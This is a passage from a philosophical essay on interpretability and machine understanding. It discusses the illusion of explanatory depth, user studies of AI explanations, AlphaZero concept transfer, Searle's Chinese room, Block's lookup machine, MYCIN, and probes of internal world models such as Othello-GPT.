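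Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker or absent when people judged their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes. In *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, Mills and Keil (2004) tested 48 children in each of three school grades. The second and fourth graders had the illusion about devices, but the children didn't have it about procedures.

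A person who thinks she knows a recipe can go through the steps and notice if one is missing. With a device, she can more easily mistake seeing the parts for knowing how they work. Rozenblit and Keil found that this illusion was stronger when a larger share of a device's parts was visible. If the same holds for neural networks, heat maps and diagrams could strengthen the illusion by making a small part of the network visible.

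Experts may also overestimate their understanding. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take this possibility seriously in scientists. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes ordinary people's explanations as coarse and full of gaps, and suggests that scientists' may not be so different. In a 2020 study, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197, and found that many trusted interpretability tools too much or misread the tools' charts. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) cites this work and warns that more explanatory material may make a system seem more trustworthy without improving anyone's understanding.

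In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues tested whether explanations of an AI model give people an illusion of understanding. They gave people without technical training explanations of single predictions and left them to work out how the model behaved in general. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), the participants felt they understood the model but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. *Irresponsible Counselors* also argues that chatbots can easily cause this illusion when people ask them for personal advice. A chatbot can turn a person's troubles into a neat story of causes and consequences, which the person may then see no reason to check. This argument is plausible, but it extrapolates from the earlier experiments.

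Adults tend to notice the illusion when they try to explain something, so asking users to write down how a model works might be an easy way to correct it. But this would only reveal gaps in their understanding. Someone with a complete but false account, such as Tom's belief that he was denied the loan because of his debts, could write it down without difficulty.

### Predicting outputs and catching mistakes

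Explanations can help people find faults. LIME's developers deliberately trained a bad classifier, which told wolves from huskies by the snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of which were wrong, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

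This is a large improvement in a measured ability. However, the study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and the fault was easy to recognise once the explanation pointed to the snow.

Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran a stricter test in 2020. They collected more than 2,100 answers from 32 undergraduates, who had to predict what models would output for pieces of text and rows of data. Because an explanation can reveal the model's output, the students did not see explanations of the cases they were tested on. Few of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped. LIME raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points on rows of data but had no clear benefit for text. The students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help them.

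Results for heat maps are similarly modest. Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues reported in 2020 that people predicted an image classifier's output correctly about 61% of the time with heat maps and 55% without. Julien Colin and colleagues tested 1,150 people in 2022 and found that the benefit varied widely between tasks.

Even when an explanation helps people predict a model's output, it can make them worse at catching the model's mistakes. In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat, and both versions made the same predictions.

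People who saw a formula that used two facts about a flat were the best at predicting the model's output. But those who saw the formula were worse at noticing when the model was badly wrong about an unusual flat. The researchers suspect that the formula gave them too much information to attend to. If the researchers had measured only how well people predicted the output, the transparent model would have looked like a clear success.

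*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) gives a theoretical reason why such results diverge. A person may want to know how a model decides, what the right answers are, or where the model's answers are wrong. An explanation derived from the model alone can show her how it decides. To learn from it where the model is wrong, she also needs some knowledge of the task. The students in the LIME study knew that wolves don't have to stand in snow. Someone who had never heard of wolves could have learned from the same explanation that the classifier relied on snow, but not that this was a mistake.

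Explanations in ordinary language can also make a weak system look competent. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), a system answered questions about pictures. The researchers sometimes gave it the pictures only in greyscale, so it had no information about colours. They expected its explanations to help people notice this limitation, but the explanations generally raised people's opinion of the system's competence, whether or not the system deserved it.

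Two studies from 2025 found similar effects with language models. Sunnie Kim and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. When the model gave supporting details, people relied more on its answers, including the wrong ones. They relied less on wrong answers when the model listed sources or its explanation was inconsistent. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

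The explanations in these two studies gave reasons to believe an answer rather than describing how the model had produced it, so people might respond differently to an accurate account of the model's workings. Still, the studies show that a user's confidence is a poor measure of whether an explanation has helped her.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The participants in these studies had to judge a model or predict its behavior. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead tried to teach people something a model had learned that the people did not know. The model was AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

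When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many possible continuations of the game. The researchers took a continuation it preferred and one it rejected, and recorded the network's activations at each step $t$ of both. They then looked for a direction $v$ in activation space such that

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} > v \cdot z_t^{-},$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations for the preferred and the rejected continuation. They favoured directions in which most of the numbers were zero, so that each would stand for as little as possible besides the idea behind the plan. They also reversed the inequality to find plans that avoid something.

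The researchers kept a direction only if examples of it helped another program learn to play similar positions and if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They then made puzzles from positions in which the best moves used the concept.

In one of these positions, White has a queen and rooks ready to attack the black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero moves its queen back and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. This takes the pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers found such concepts difficult to put into words without oversimplifying, so they taught them through examples.

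Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each player saw between 36 and 48 puzzles in all.

| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These are small samples. If each of the three phases had the same number of puzzles, the percentages correspond to 12 puzzles per phase for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. The fourth player then improved from six correct answers to seven, which is a difference of one puzzle. If the teaching had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse, all four would still improve with probability

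$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{16} \approx 6\%.$$

All the players saw AlphaZero's solutions, so nobody knows how much they would have improved through practice alone. The study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, and didn't test whether the players went on to win more games. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut and colleagues say only that the results "suggest" an improvement. In the abstract, they call the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept.

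The players' comments also indicated that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans. But people often feel that they understand when they don't, so the scores are more valuable evidence, even though there are few of them. In Buschmeier and colleagues' terms, the study tested enabledness rather than comprehension, because the players had to find the right moves but didn't have to state the principle behind them. Like the person with the orrery, they may have grasped something they couldn't fully express.

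The players learned about chess rather than about AlphaZero's network. The researchers had to examine the network to find the concepts, but the players didn't need to know which layer a concept came from or how the network computed its moves.

### Learning about the world through a model

Chess is an unusually good subject to learn from a model, because people know all the rules and can test a plan by playing it out. In medicine, what Sullivan calls link uncertainty is usually much greater. She thinks this uncertainty limits understanding through a model far more than ignorance of the model's inner workings does.

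In one argument, Sullivan compares a neural network to a program that computes factorials. The factorial of 5 is $5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 120$. A climate model might need such numbers, and a programmer could compute them in several ways. As long as the results are right, scientists can learn about the climate without knowing which way the programmer chose. Sullivan thinks a network's inner details can be similarly unimportant.

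Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in 2022 that the comparison fails. Anyone who knows what a factorial is can say in one line what the program should output for every number. Nobody can do this for a network that recognises handwritten digits. Even if each picture has only 28 × 28 pixels, and each pixel is either black or white, the number of possible pictures is

$$2^{28 \times 28} = 2^{784} \approx 10^{236}.$$

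The standard collection of handwritten digits has labels for 70,000 pictures. For other pictures, scientists have no short rule that gives the correct answer and no short description of what the network will output.

Räz and Beisbart accept that people can gain a weak kind of understanding through such a network. A network that predicts disease from medical records shows that the records contain enough information to make the predictions, and it may suggest where to look for causes. Someone who learns which things go together also has some objectual understanding of the field. But to understand why a patient fell ill, she needs something close to a correct explanation, which accurate predictions alone don't provide.

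One of their examples is a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. Researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One model, which used readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, but only because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A neural network made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because they couldn't tell whether it had learned this pattern or others like it.

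Sullivan could say that the problem in the pneumonia case was a weak link between the model and the world. Räz and Beisbart answer that people often have to learn what a model relies on before they can tell whether the link is weak, so the two problems can't be fully separated. The case supports their answer. But a single readable rule was enough to reveal the problem, so the case doesn't show that people must understand the whole model.

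Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, asks what a person would need in order to understand an event when all she has is a network's prediction of it. He begins with weather forecasts. In 2021, Jonathan Weyn and colleagues used an ensemble of 32 networks to predict the weather from earlier data, with almost no meteorology built in. The forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading European model. If such a network correctly predicts a thunderstorm, Beisbart thinks a person understands why the storm happened only if she meets five conditions:

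- She has an explanation of the storm that contains nothing irrelevant.
- The explanation is true, or at least fits the evidence in the most important respects.
- She accepts it.
- She can reason with it, for instance about what would have happened in slightly different conditions.
- She has good grounds for accepting it.

He leaves the feeling of understanding off the list because people can feel they understand something when they don't. The network can provide the explanation only if it contains one, and scientists typically don't know whether it does. Even if it does, they can't accept or reason with an explanation they haven't identified.

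Erasmus and colleagues would say that the weights and the input already explain the network's output. But that explains only why the network predicted a storm. Beisbart's conditions concern the storm itself, and a complete record of the network's arithmetic might contain no information about what caused it.

His conclusion is limited to people who only read off the network's predictions. He accepts that a network can contribute to understanding when scientists use it as one tool in a longer investigation, for instance to find out which factors matter.

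Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* (2025), adds that people want explanations of models for different ultimate reasons. Audience members at one conference had to choose between a human surgeon whose patients had a 15% chance of dying and a robot surgeon whose patients had a 2% chance, without being able to ask how the robot worked. All but one chose the human. An explanation might have persuaded more of them to accept the robot, with the ultimate aim of saving lives. When an employer uses a program to reject applicants, the ultimate aim of an explanation may be to establish who is responsible. In science, Boge argues, explaining a model is only a means to the ultimate aim of understanding the world.

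Boge describes three ways scientists can use a model to understand its subject. They can find out how the model makes its predictions and learn a new approach to the subject from it, which is roughly what happened with the chess players. They can build a separate, readable model that matches the predictions, as some physicists have done by finding a short formula that reproduces what a network has learned. Or they can try to learn from the predictions alone, though Boge agrees with Räz and Beisbart that this usually provides much weaker understanding than a suitable explanation would.

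A readable copy of a network has the advantage that scientists already know how to work with formulas. As Boge points out, though, they have mostly tried this on data they already understood well, and it may be much harder with unfamiliar data. A formula can also copy a network's mistakes. If the pneumonia network had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death, an accurate formula for its predictions would also have predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. A doctor would have known to distrust this, but in a field where nobody knew the equivalent of the intensive-care explanation, people might have mistaken such a result for a discovery.

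## Whether a system we can read thereby understands

Anyone who can read a clock can follow how Nanda and colleagues' network adds modulo 113. Having followed it, one may want to say that the network understands addition. People rarely spell out why, but the thought seems to rest on an argument like this:

1. People can express what goes on inside the system in concepts they grasp.
2. The system produces its outputs through what those concepts describe.
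3. To produce outputs in that way is to grasp the concepts.
4. So the system understands its outputs.

Interpretability research provides evidence about the first two premises. A label that fits a unit only in one collection of texts counts against the first, and a probe that finds information the network never uses counts against the second. Both premises are well supported for the adding network, since deleting parts of it had the effects expected from the description.

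The third premise is philosophical. Nanda and colleagues could replace more units with formulas and learn more about how the network adds, but they still wouldn't know whether adding this way amounts to grasping what a sum is, which depends on what it takes to have a concept. The best way to test the premise is with fully readable systems, because any remaining doubt about whether they understand can't be due to missing information.

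### Leibniz's mill

In the *Monadology* (1714), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagines a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged in proportion until a visitor can walk into it as into a mill. The visitor finds only "parts which work one upon another" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*) and nothing that explains a perception.

The visitor can see everything in the mill and describe it in familiar concepts of shape and motion. Leibniz takes this as a reason to deny that the machinery explains thought, which is nearly the opposite of the conclusion reached in the argument above. His reasoning is unclear. Duncan, in *Leibniz’s Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, notes that some readers think Leibniz relies on the inexplicability of perception and others on the unity of the subject who perceives.

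Leibniz's argument is weak if he means only that a visitor to the mill wouldn't see a perception among its parts. Someone who walked through an enlarged copy of the adding network would see many multiplications but no angles. The angles are there, and she would find them if she knew what to calculate. But anyone who thinks that a readable machine understands still has the difficulty of saying what the visitor should look for.

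### The Chinese room

Searle's (1980) target in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer that he didn't, because it contained a "script" of what people normally do in restaurants.

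Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him how to match symbols by their shapes and which symbols to hand out in return. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he hands out answers, but he doesn't know this. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, which he understands, but he understands nothing in Chinese even though he does everything the program requires. Searle concludes that no computer understands a story just because it runs the right program.

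Anyone who knows English can read the rule book line by line, but each line can be read in two ways. Searle reads a line as "after this shape, write that one", while the programmer reads it as "if the food was burned, the customer didn't eat it". If the first premise refers to concepts of shape, the argument could prove at most that the system grasps shapes. If it refers to burned food, the programmer has supplied the concept, and the man who applies the rule doesn't need it. A process can therefore fit a concept that the person carrying it out lacks.

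In 1978, Schank explained that by "understand" he meant that his program could create a linked chain of causes representing what happened in the story. The third premise is true on that definition, but only because he chose to use the word this way. By 2015 he was saying that no computer could "understand when you tell it something".

Many critics reply that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rule book, scratch paper and stored symbols. Searle calls this the systems reply, and answers that he could memorise everything in the room and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. A critic might say that some subsystem in him knows it, but Searle thinks the same reasoning would imply that his stomach understands, since one can also describe digestion as information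 processing.

The philosopher David Cole denies that Searle would become the system by memorising the rules. Suppose somebody asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will not be about Searle or draw on his memories or opinions. If anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that nobody there understands it. This is a good reply to Searle's inference, but it gives no positive reason to think that there is anyone else.

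The robot reply puts the computer in a body with a television camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have some connection with things such as hamburgers. Searle says the camera would only send him more symbols, and he wouldn't know that they came from a camera. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that a little man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of connection between symbols and things, but that this doesn't show every kind is wrong. He admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was.

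The robot reply doesn't help the argument from readability, even if it succeeds. If a symbol means hamburger partly because of how it is connected to hamburgers, someone could read every rule in the book without learning what the symbol means.

### A machine that looks up its answers

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that is even easier to read. Its programmers list every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge types again, the machine looks for one that begins with all three lines so far, and it continues until time runs out.

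Nobody could build it. Suppose the judge had only 1,000 possible sentences to choose from at each turn. After ten turns there would be

$$1{,}000^{10} = 10^{30}$$

possible sequences of questions, and the machine would need a stored reply for each. But Block needs only the possibility of such a machine, which would talk as sensibly as a person for as long as the test lasted.

We can understand exactly how this machine produces its outputs from a one-sentence description. Yet hardly anyone would say that it understands a question about breakfast. Its answers make sense because programmers wrote them. A system can therefore be perfectly readable without giving us any reason to think it understands.

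Block concludes instead that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. On this view, two systems could behave the same way in every actual and possible situation even though only one of them was intelligent. This offers some support to people who look inside networks for signs of understanding, because it makes what they find relevant.

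Hanoch Ben-Yami replied in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the machine lacks intelligence, but that its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows this. He compares it to a suitor who recites love poetry that somebody else whispers to him. The comparison seems to me to help Block, because a woman who heard only the poetry would have no reason to doubt the suitor until she learned where his lines came from.

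### MYCIN

A defender can object that the readable parts of the room and the table have nothing to do with hamburgers or breakfast. That objection doesn't apply to MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. They worked out its several hundred rules with specialists. One rule, in paraphrase, was that if an organism is Gram-positive (it keeps a certain dye), round, and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that it is a streptococcus.

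If two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths $x$ and $y$, MYCIN combined them like this:

$$x + y(1 - x)$$

When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths of 0.7 and 0.4, MYCIN combined them as 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. If MYCIN asked a doctor for a test result, she could type "WHY" to see the rule it was trying to apply. If she typed "HOW", it listed the rules that had led to a conclusion. These explanations were faithful because the program printed the same rules that it used.

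MYCIN also gave good advice. In a test published in 1979, eight outside specialists assessed treatments for ten patients with meningitis, without knowing who had recommended them. They found MYCIN's treatment acceptable in 52 of 80 ratings. The best-rated of five Stanford faculty members got 50.

The first two premises are therefore true of MYCIN by design, and its rules use the concepts that doctors use. But John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, pointed out in 1984 that the program contained no knowledge of doctors, hospitals or death. When he entered the case of a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would have killed the bacteria, but without fluids the patient would have died long before the two weeks were up.

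William Clancey found another kind of gap in MYCIN's rules when he tried to use them for teaching. One rule was not to give tetracycline to children under eight. A doctor knows that the drug can permanently stain growing teeth, and that she might give it anyway if a child's life depended on it. MYCIN contained only the rule, so it could not have shown a student the reason for it.

Brandom holds that having a concept means knowing what follows from it. By that standard, MYCIN perhaps has a small part of the concept of tetracycline, and one could say it understands a little. Searle would disagree, since he thinks a computer's understanding "is not just (like my understanding of German) partial or incomplete; it is zero." Reading MYCIN's rules can't settle this disagreement, because both sides accept what the rules contain. But the rules do show exactly which inferences the program can't make,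 and a doctor who relies on its advice needs to know these limits whether or not the program understands anything.

### Readability as a reason to deny understanding

Eduardo Garrido-Merchán and Carlos Blanco side with Searle. Their *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?* (2024) describes expert systems such as MYCIN as essentially databases with an unusual search procedure. If a programmer enters the fact that a dog is an animal and the rule that every animal is a living being, the system will return "dog" when a user asks for a living being. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco do not consider this understanding.

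A neural network is more flexible than an expert system because it extracts patterns from data, but Garrido-Merchán and Blanco argue that it too only processes signs in a finite number of steps. They leave a subject's inner grasp of meaning out of the explanation because we can in principle follow every step from a machine's instructions to its response. They also cite an experiment in which a network correctly recognised a photograph of a panda. After researchers added a faint pattern of noise, the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although people still saw a panda.

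Their examples include GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, which are now old, but the argument about steps doesn't depend on how capable a system is. Searle makes a similar point about a robot that behaves just like a person. He would find it irresistible to credit the robot with a mind until he learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour.

This argument would also show that people don't understand. Neuroscientists may one day trace every step between a person's hearing a question and answering it. They could then explain her answer without mentioning understanding, but nobody would conclude that she hadn't understood the question. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has similarly applied Searle's argument to the brain, pointing out that it works by changing concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco can answer that people know from their own experience that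 they understand. But then the case against machine understanding rests on machines' lack of experience, and whether anyone can follow their steps is irrelevant.

The panda example is better evidence, because it shows that the network's criterion for pandas differs from ours. However, Garrido-Merchán and Blanco accept that developers can train networks to resist such attacks. If the mistake counts against understanding, resisting the attack should count at least slightly for it, but they don't treat it that way.

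### Brains that nobody has read

People attributed understanding to one another long before anyone knew what neurons were. A teacher decides whether a pupil understands fractions by giving him problems and listening to his reasons, and she wouldn't learn much more from a scan of his brain. So a system doesn't have to be readable to understand, and a large network may understand something even though nobody can read it.

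Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, base a broader argument on this fact. In their main example, a program called SmartCredit gives Lucie a credit score of 550, and her bank refuses her a mortgage. She asks what makes 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, which has ten layers of 128 units and therefore 9 × 128², or about 150,000, connections. She points to a unit that has output 13,483 and asks what that number shows about her. The bank replies that the number means nothing on its own.

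Cappelen and Dever think Lucie is wrong to look inside the network for what an output means, because its meaning depends on things outside the network, such as its training and the purpose people use it for. Their example is an app that assesses moles. If a mischievous programmer changed the display from "Malignancy chance = 73%" to "Subject is guilty of second degree murder", the app would still be a detector of malignant moles, because its training made it one.

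Cappelen and Dever then compare the program with people, who have always explained and justified their decisions without knowing what their neurons were doing. Explaining a system's decisions therefore doesn't require knowing its inner computation. They find it "exceedingly tempting" to conclude that such knowledge is also irrelevant. If so, they say, it is a mistake to pursue explainable AI by investigating the network.

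The first conclusion is right, and their account of meaning is also a problem for the argument from readability. If the meaning of a unit's activation depends partly on the network's history, researchers can't establish that it represents irregular borders just by studying the weights. (In practice they seldom try to. They show the network photographs, which is already a way of looking at its connections with the world.)

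But showing that something is unnecessary doesn't show that it's irrelevant. Most people can tell the time without opening a watch, but the gears matter if it runs slow. Both models fitted Tom's refusal letter, and the bank could have trained them on the same old decisions and used them for the same purpose, yet they treat a new job differently. External facts may determine that an input means "years in the current job" without determining what the model does with it.

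The comparison with people is also limited because a teacher who listens to a pupil's reasons can draw on what she knows about children, who have bodies and upbringings much like her own. Cappelen and Dever emphasise how little of this AI systems share with us. They say they are not trying to settle Searle's dispute, and they leave open whether SmartCredit understands "credit" or only produces scores that are about credit. So their argument doesn't show that AI systems understand anything.

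### Readable structure as evidence

The best way to defend the argument from readability is to weaken its third premise. A defender can hold that having a certain inner structure is evidence of understanding, as a fever is evidence of an infection, while granting that understanding doesn't consist in having that structure.

Such evidence would be useful because behaviour is often ambiguous. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (2021) discusses tests in which a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. By then, language models got about 97% of one set of such questions right, roughly as many as people did. In one example, "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going slower", "it" is the truck. A model could get this right just by associating sports cars with speed and mail trucks with slowness. A second model might represent the two vehicles and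 which one overtook the other. Both would give the same answer, but a researcher who could read both models might be able to tell them apart.

In 2002, the AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt argued that it is easier to establish that a machine understands than that a person does, because we can see exactly how a machine works.

How much such evidence is worth depends on how often the structure occurs in systems that don't understand. In terms of probability,

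$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{structure} \mid \text{understands})}{P(\text{structure} \mid \text{doesn't understand})}.$$

Suppose someone starts with even odds that a system understands overtaking, and thinks that 80% of systems that understand it would represent the two vehicles separately, compared with 20% of systems that don't. Finding this structure raises the odds to four to one. Doctors can estimate such percentages for fever from patients whose infections they have confirmed in another way. Nobody has a collection of machines known to understand, so these figures have to come from a view about what understanding is. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco would probably say that the structure is equally likely with or without a subject who grasps its meaning, in which case finding it leaves the odds unchanged.

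Block's table also shows that the evidence comes from what a researcher finds when she reads a system, not from the fact that she can read it. She should think understanding less likely if she finds a stored list of answers, and more likely if she finds parts that stand for the two vehicles and that the model uses again for a cyclist and a bus. The second inference holds at least for someone who thinks that to have a concept is to be able to recombine it and reason with it. Simon and Eisenstadt recognised that such evidence isn't enough by itself, and held that nobody could settle whether machines understand without a definition of "understand" that provides a test.

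## Whether internal models give networks understanding of their own

Simon and Eisenstadt asked for a single definition of understanding. Chen and colleagues instead offer several, and ask anyone who claims that a machine understands something to say which one they mean. They treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target. "Does AI understand language?" is hard to answer partly because it specifies neither. The system could be language models in general, one trained model, that model with access to the internet, or the model together with the person who prompts it. The target could be English grammar, the meanings of words, or many other things.

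Chen and colleagues divide accounts of understanding into two types. On a model-based account, a system understands a target because of what it has inside, such as a representation whose parts depend on one another in the same way as the target's parts. On an ability-based account, a system understands a target because of what it can do, such as answer questions correctly.

Either kind of account can also require the right causal history. If an image classifier outputs "class 949", we can tell from its history that this means strawberries, because people trained it on photographs of strawberries. Similarly, an AI therapist might have had many conversations with a patient called Alex. Another Alex has never used the program, but she is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same state. Anyone who thinks the program understands only the first Alex must think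 that history matters, since nothing in its present state fits one Alex better than the other. The other requirement an account might add is experience, which the mother has in mind when she says that her daughter doesn't know what love is.

### A table and an equation

Chen and colleagues compare two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past measurements. The other calculates

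$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\, g\, t^2,$$

where $t$ is the time in seconds and $g$ is about 9.8 metres per second squared. On a certain test, the table gets 83% of the answers right and the equation gets 76%.

The table can be more accurate than the equation because real measurements include the effect of air resistance, which the equation ignores. Suppose a ball falls 42 metres in three seconds. The table contains that figure, while the equation gives 44.1. But if the table has entries only for whole seconds, it doesn't give the distance for 2.5 seconds, whereas the equation gives 30.6 metres, which is at least close.

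| Account | Which program understands falling better? |
|---|---|
| Model-based | The equation, because it contains the relation between time and distance |
| Ability-based, judged by this test | The table, by 83% to 76% |
| Ability-based, judged by new times | The equation, because the table has no entry for them |
| With a required causal history | It depends on the target: the table has a direct link to particular falls, but the equation may have a better claim to understand gravity |
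| With required experience | No clear verdict |

Two scientists can therefore agree on both percentages and still disagree about which program understands more. One may think that understanding consists in doing well on the test, while the other thinks that scores are only evidence of something inside the program, and so might reach a different conclusion after looking inside. Similarly, a law graduate's exam score is good evidence that she can do things the exam didn't test, because people who pass can usually do those things, but the same score may be worse evidence about a language model.

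The model-based verdict seems right as a comparison, but the understanding it identifies may be slight. A person who understands the equation can replace 9.8 with 1.6 and work out that an object on the moon falls 3.2 metres in two seconds. The program accepts only a time, so it can't do this unless someone rewrites it. Chen and colleagues leave open whether an internal model must connect with more general knowledge to count as deep understanding.

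Barman, de Regt and colleagues proposed an ability-based test in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024). They would ask people and machines for facts, then explanations, then what would happen if circumstances were different. The table of falls could answer some of the factual questions but none of the others. Block's imaginary machine could pass the whole test, but nobody could build it. So good answers to enough new questions may be strong evidence of understanding even for someone who holds a model-based account.

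### Concepts, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue in detail that internal models can give language models understanding. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and distinguish three tiers, each with its own mechanism.

The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, which connects the different ways one thing can appear. Its mechanism is a direction in activation space. The Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude responds to the bridge's name, to descriptions in several languages and to photographs. Its strongest responses are only to that bridge, so "famous landmark" would be the wrong label. The experiment that made Claude describe itself as the bridge showed that the direction also affects what the model writes.

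Many philosophers hold that someone who has a concept must be able to apply it wrongly. Beckmann and Queloz answer that the direction has a function because training preserved it for what it does, much as natural selection gave the heart a function. If the direction becomes active for the wrong bridge, it has failed to perform that function.

Attention makes a word's representation depend on its context. For each word, an attention component computes a list of numbers, compares it with lists computed for earlier words, and copies information from the closest matches. If "water", "mud" and "fish" came earlier, the representation of "bank" ends up with the features of a riverbank.

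The middle tier is what Beckmann and Queloz call state-of-the-world understanding, which connects concepts by facts that could have been otherwise. In a simplified case, one unit stands for the Golden Gate Bridge and another for being in San Francisco. A single large weight from the first to the second then stores the fact that the bridge is there. Real networks use directions instead of single units, and one layer can retrieve several facts at once. With invented numbers, its weights might turn the bridge direction into

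$$0.9 \times \text{San Francisco} + 1.0 \times \text{completed in 1937} + 0.8 \times \text{designed by Joseph Strauss}.$$

This looks rather like another look-up table. It is better than a table of sentences, because any description that activates the bridge direction will retrieve the facts. But a weight from one unit to another works only one way, and this may affect what models can do. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) reported that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time in questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but could name the child 33% of the time when given the parent. A person who understands that two people are mother and son can usually use the fact both ways.

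The highest tier is principled understanding, in which one compact procedure replaces many separate facts. The main example is the network that adds modulo 113. Beckmann and Queloz also describe a simpler procedure, the induction head, which completes repeated phrases. If a text contains "Michael Jordan" and later "Michael", one attention component marks "Jordan" as the word that follows "Michael", and a component in a later layer finds this mark and copies "Jordan". The procedure works for random words, so it is more general than a memorised phrase. Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as principled understanding, however, because it doesn't connect any facts.

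Beckmann and Queloz concede that models find it harder to discover a new principle while answering a question than to apply one from training. Their evidence is ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. This evidence is now out of date, at least for the original puzzles, on which the ARC Prize Foundation reports a score of 97.5% in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). But for Beckmann and Queloz, a score can't settle whether a model understands, because understanding depends on the mechanism that produced the answers.

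### A board inside the network

The facts in the middle tier stay fixed after training. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello to test whether it could also track something that changes.

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A player must place each disc so that at least one of her opponent's discs lies in a straight line between the new disc and another of her own. All the discs in between then change colour. For example, if a row consists of an empty square, two white discs and a black disc, in that order, Black can play on the empty square and turn the whole row black. A disc may change colour many times, so you can't tell its current colour from the move that placed it.

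The network learned to predict legal next moves from lists of moves alone, such as "E3, D3, C5", without being given the rules or shown a board. In one test, the researchers trained it without any games that began with a particular move, which excluded about a quarter of all possible games. The network still predicted legal moves in the excluded games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes did badly, but probes that were themselves small neural networks had error rates as low as 1.7%.

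A sceptic can object that the probes, rather than the networks, may have worked out the board position. The moves determine the position, so a sufficiently powerful probe could calculate it from any good record of the moves. Beckmann and Queloz compare the case to a climate model that has no variable for jet streams. An expert could find jet streams in the model's numbers, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams.

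Neel Nanda and others weakened this objection in 2023. They trained linear probes to tell "mine" from "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black from white. These simple probes read the board almost perfectly. It helps to see why the choice of words mattered:

| Player to move | Whose disc | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Black |
| Black | Yours | White |
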